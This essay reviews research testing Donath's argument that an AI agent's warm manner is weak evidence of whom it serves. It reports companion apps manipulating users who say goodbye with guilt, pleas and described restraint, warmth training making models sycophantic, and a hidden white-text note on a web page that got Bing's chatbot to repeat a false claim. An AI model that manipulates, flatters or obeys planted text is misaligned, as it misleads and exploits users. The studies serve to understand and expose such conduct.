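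For some purposes, an agent may not need to care at all. Donath's example in the 2020 chapter is Woebot, a chatbot that offered exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. An exercise can relieve someone's anxiety whether or not the software feels sympathy. In 2018 Donath also considered the view that caring for an artificial pet is good practice for caring in general, since compassion may grow with use.

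On the other side, Donath gives the example of playing fetch. People throw a ball for a dog because the dog enjoys it, so there seems to be little point in throwing one for a machine that enjoys nothing. This is a good reason not to confuse a robot with a dog, but it is a weak objection to a therapy program, because the program's purpose is to help the user.

Simulated empathy can be worth having, but people who use it still need to know who operates the agent. Researchers who study persuasive robots often say they want to help people take their pills or make better decisions. Donath replies that the techniques are not limited to such uses. The issue is especially serious for therapy programs, because people tell them things that would be valuable to an advertiser.

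In her 2023 essay she goes further, arguing that persuasive assistants threaten free will even when they are meant to benefit the user. This claim seems too strong when someone asks a program to nag them about exercise, since they chose the goal and can drop it. It is more convincing when the operator chooses the goal.

### Disclosure and agents that answer to users

One remedy is to make agents identify themselves. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to state clearly that a chatbot is not human if it could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. Such a notice would have helped Lara, who took the chatbot Julia for a person. It would have done little for AIBO owners or Alexa users, who already knew they were dealing with machines. The notice also need not reveal whose interests the chatbot serves, the question Donath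 most wants people to ask.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose to change whom agents serve. They distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, who deal with both. They expect large technology companies to build "platform agents", go-betweens that favor the company. They want governments and developers to promote "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users and run on the users' devices or in an encrypted private cloud.

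Each agent would carry credentials that describe its abilities and trace its actions to an accountable person or company. The credentials could also certify a duty of loyalty to the user. They would be conventional signals, like a police badge, and would need someone to check them and punish fraud. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with credentialed agents, which would spare people most of the checking. Independent clearinghouses would watch for fraud and collusion between agents and provide a way to seek redress. The identifier that links an agent to its operator would probably be anonymized, so it might allow punishment without revealing the operator to the user.

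Running an agent on the user's own device protects privacy better, because without a connection to its maker, the agent cannot report what the user says. But its maker could still have trained it to favor certain products. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capable agents to need more computing power than such devices can provide for some time, so they call for affordable public computing and for AI models that the big platforms don't own. This would also address a problem Donath raised in her essay for Imagining the Digital Future, where she expected that only a few people would be able to afford certified independent assistants.

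Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. People may prefer platform agents for their convenience, and platforms may block competing agents unless regulators stop them. Developers also don't yet know how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to anyone. And a company that starts out building agents for users may later find it more profitable to build them for itself. Partly for this reason, Kapoor and colleagues favor models with openly available weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. A user with a copy can keep running it after the company changes its plans.

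## Tests of the argument in experiments and deployed systems

Donath's argument about artificial agents depends on three testable claims: that an agent's manner affects people even when they know they are dealing with a machine, that this manner is weak evidence of what lies behind it, and that operators will exploit this. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested parts of the argument, mostly for other purposes.

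### The same sympathy under two labels

Researchers can test how much people care what lies behind kind words by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. The Hebrew University Psychology Department's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine such studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, but some people believed that another participant had written theirs, and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed in a human author rated the reply as more empathic by about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a random member of that group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group roughly 60% of the time.

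Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study as a class project, with a newer model and 272 people. The difference was somewhat larger, at 0.47 standard deviations. The label clearly affected whether the author seemed to share the person's feelings or want to help. Its effect on whether the author seemed to understand was smaller and could have been chance. People may therefore believe more readily that a machine understands them than that it cares. But both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so the AI label reduced their value only slightly.

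The wording of a reply can affect how empathetic it seems more than the label saying who wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to questions on an online forum. Participants gave the chatbot's replies an average of 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. They also gave higher ratings to replies they thought a physician had written, and the two effects added together. The chatbot's replies were therefore rated highest when they were attributed to a physician, which gives a dishonest operator a reason to hide that a chatbot wrote them.

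Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, labeled every reply truthfully and let people choose between a human and an AI. In three studies, 543 participants in total imagined events such as a father's death and picked who would respond. In a fourth, 148 people described situations from their own lives. Participants chose the human in 57% to 62% of cases, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard. The gap in rated quality was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 when the study used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for their quality, including some written by crisis responders.

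The ratings of effort are the most relevant to signaling theory. In all four studies, participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more it made them feel heard. So people still inferred effort from the text when they knew that a machine had produced it in seconds. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have found the question odd and answered as if the AI were a person. The human replies also came from strangers. A clumsy message from a friend might mean more than a polished one from ChatGPT, because the friend's effort is evidence about the friendship.

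AI's advantage does not hold in every study when its replies are correctly labeled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard whether a correctly labeled reply came from a human or an AI. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, still reports the same general pattern, in which people rate AI's words higher, rate replies lower when they are labeled as AI, and prefer empathy from humans.

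People can also be too suspicious of a machine. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray each other. Each version of a bot played 50 rounds against at least 150 people. When the bot posed as a person, it got more cooperation from its partners than real people did. When it disclosed that it was a bot, people cooperated with it less than with another human, although its strategy would have earned both sides more points. Telling players that they would do better to treat the bot as human had no effect. Unlike the passive believers Donath describes, these players distrusted the bot and earned fewer points as a result.

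These experiments show that words can comfort people who know that a machine wrote them. An operator could exploit that, but none of the researchers was trying to, and none had anything to gain by misleading people about a product or collecting their secrets.

### Longer answers sound more competent

A language model can lengthen a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people take this into account.

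Researchers showed 301 people in the United States questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. One group saw the models' normal explanations and thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Another group saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

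The finding that people overestimated accuracy is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to confident, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who correctly judged a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. This doesn't affect the result about length, which comes from comparing explanations with one another. The models are now several generations old, but the result doesn't seem to depend on their being weak. If anything, a better model's remaining errors are harder for a layperson to spot.

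### Whether a model's manner can reflect its internal state

Language models complicate Donath's premise that a machine's manner reflects only its designer's choices, because they have internal states that designers did not set by hand. Some of these states help predict whether an answer is right. For example, Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer tracks accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions.

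The models' normal explanations told readers little about how confident the models were. In an illustration from Steyvers and colleagues, the model assigns its answer a 46% probability of being correct, while the reader estimates 95%. When the explanations were worded to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates came closer to the model's, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

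A designer can make a machine's expressions of doubt informative, so Donath's premise needs that qualification. But a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the designer has done so, because "I'm not certain" looks the same whether it reflects a low probability or an instruction to sound modest. Unless someone independent tests how often the model is right when it sounds sure, readers can trust the phrase only as much as they trust the operator.

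Warmer models may be less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its instructions for producing warmer replies included validating the user's feelings and using a tone suited to a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. If a warmer style reduces reliability despite that precaution, a designer who adds friendliness for its own sake may unintentionally make the system less competent.

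This means a machine's warmth is not a neutral decoration, but it still isn't evidence of care. Even if researchers found an internal state that reliably produced a model's sympathetic words, the same model could favor a sponsor's products. Goodwill concerns what the agent and its operator will do when their interests conflict with the user's, and a feeling, or something like one, does not settle that.

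### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best field evidence on what happens when AI makes a signal easier to produce comes from applications for freelance work. The senders are human, so the evidence bears on the honesty condition but not directly on artificial agents. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application included a price and a short letter. They used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

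Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter. Even differences of a minute could help separate good workers from bad ones, because applicants could expect to earn so little from each application. About 29 people applied for each job and the winning bid averaged $113, so an application brought in less than $4 on average, and the winner still had to do the work. Workers who spent more time wrote better-tailored letters and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

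Employers seem to have known this. Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $25.67. From March 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. By then the site had its own letter-writing tool, whose letters scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among applicants who used the tool, those who spent more time had lower scores. Tailored letters no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well.

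Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters are completely uninformative. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed those changes, and the simulation assumes a more extreme case than the actual market, where employers still gave tailored letters some weight in 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch in April 2023. They compared workers whose membership included the tool with workers whose membership did not, using data on 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs. Using the tool improved tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had written poorly tailored letters gained the most. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. Employers turned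 instead to workers' records on the site, and the correlation between reputation and hearing back rose by 22%.

Signaling theory would predict that substitution, because a record of finished jobs is much harder to fake than a letter. The substitution also hurts newcomers, who have no record. The decline hurt honest writers too. It affected letters written without the site's tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it, although some of those writers may have used ChatGPT.

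Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. This conflicts less with Galdin and Silbert than it seems to, because their simulation predicts only a 1.5% fall in hiring and a 5% fall in wages, and totals can stay the same while different people get the work. Cui and colleagues also followed the market for only five months after the launch.

The way workers use the tool may still carry a little of the old signal. Most workers sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but a given worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent more time editing. Workers may also have edited more carefully when a job suited them, so the editing may not have caused the offers.

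### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Unlike the AI on Freelancer.com, which helps people send a signal, the AI in a companion app is itself the sender and is controlled by a company, which is the situation that worries Donath. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations on each app in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They then classified the companion's reply to the goodbye. Manipulative replies included "You're leaving already?", pleas not to abandon the companion and descriptions of the companion grabbing the user's arm.

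| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would behave better. Its result supports Donath's advice to look at the operator. But Flourish is only one company, and the other apps' rates don't closely track their sources of revenue. Chai, for example, carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five.

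An experiment with 1,161 adults tested whether such replies work. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six responses. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, while those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. They stayed out of curiosity and did not report expecting to enjoy the conversation more. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found the same effect whether the conversation had lasted 5 minutes or 15, so the effect doesn't require a long relationship. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to a chatbot they hadn't used before, and an extra minute of conversation is a small harm.

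In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after a needy plea and 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic. People rated that message as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they were no more inclined to leave.

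These results make it doubtful that the companies planned their apps' replies carefully. A company that wanted to keep people talking at the least risk would mostly try to arouse curiosity. Yet only about 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit did so, while about 34% made needy pleas or described physical restraint. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes of harmful traits in companions, including commercial incentives, engagement targets and training data that already contains the behavior. The paper is conceptual and does not test which cause matters most. A model trained on romantic fiction might cling to users without anyone intending it. Users would feel the same pressure, and it could still count as deception under Sætra's definition, which depends on the effect on the person deceived.

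### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2018 Donath predicted that companion robots would become an advertising medium. By late 2026 ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people use each week, had become one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reports that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns in the eight months since ads began, and that ads would be available in 89 countries. The company tells advertisers that they can reach people as they "explore, compare and decide what to buy".

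These ads are more obvious than the subtle hints Donath imagined. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows ads with product pictures and buttons, which appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports that OpenAI was testing ads in the processing time between prompts. A user can recognize such an ad and discount it, as a newspaper reader can.

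The choice of ads is closer to Donath's concern. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system in which a language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction. What people tell ChatGPT therefore helps determine which ads they see. They may tell it more than they would type into a search box because it answers like an attentive listener.

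This is good evidence that a leading operator now has customers other than its users, but it isn't evidence that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says published principles guide its advertising. Outsiders could check for such influence by asking ChatGPT to compare similar products and seeing whether it favors companies that advertise.

### Writing meant to sway the machine

An agent with an honest operator may still not be trustworthy, because other people can try to influence it. In *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, Donath and Schneier (2024) compare this to the history of search engines. Google could not judge the quality of a page directly, so it relied on cues such as links from other sites. Once people knew this, they built networks of worthless sites that linked to one another. When a rumor spread that Google also counted the time readers spent on a page,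 writers padded their material, which may be why online recipes begin with long reminiscences.

Donath and the security expert Schneier expect a similar industry to grow around language models. Companies will want chatbots to recommend their brands, and lobbyists will want them to repeat their views on the climate or immigration. Their one example is a harmless prank by the computer scientist Mark Riedl. He put a note on his website, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert, and for a while Bing's chatbot did.

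The prank shows why this kind of deception is hard to deter. The note took almost no effort to write, and human visitors, who might have objected, could not see it. The chatbot then repeated the claim as its own statement, so users could not judge the source. One prank, which soon stopped working, can't show how common or effective such manipulation is. But it complicates Donath's question about whom an agent serves, because an agent that serves its user can still pass on a stranger's lie.

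### Why employers adjusted and others may not

In both the experiments and the field studies, AI could produce the outward signs of effort with almost no actual effort. The site's tool more than doubled the average cover letter score, and Wenger's participants thought ChatGPT's expressions of sympathy showed more effort than a person's.

The studies differ on whether people learn to discount those signs. Employers on Freelancer.com relied less on tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch, although they couldn't see who had used it. Wenger's participants knew which replies came from AI and were still impressed by them. One likely reason is that an employer soon finds out whether the work is any good and loses money if it isn't. Employers who had hired recently adjusted more than others. Someone who wants comfort may get it from the words themselves, and later events may never reveal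 that nobody cared. Experiments could test this explanation by giving an agent's operator something to gain from bad advice, letting only some participants see the results of following it, and measuring whether they become more cautious than the rest.

The evidence on penalties is also mixed. People said they would abandon a clingy companion, yet clingy apps are among the most downloaded. People may still abandon these apps after downloading them. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, but they did not measure whether the clingiest apps lose the most.
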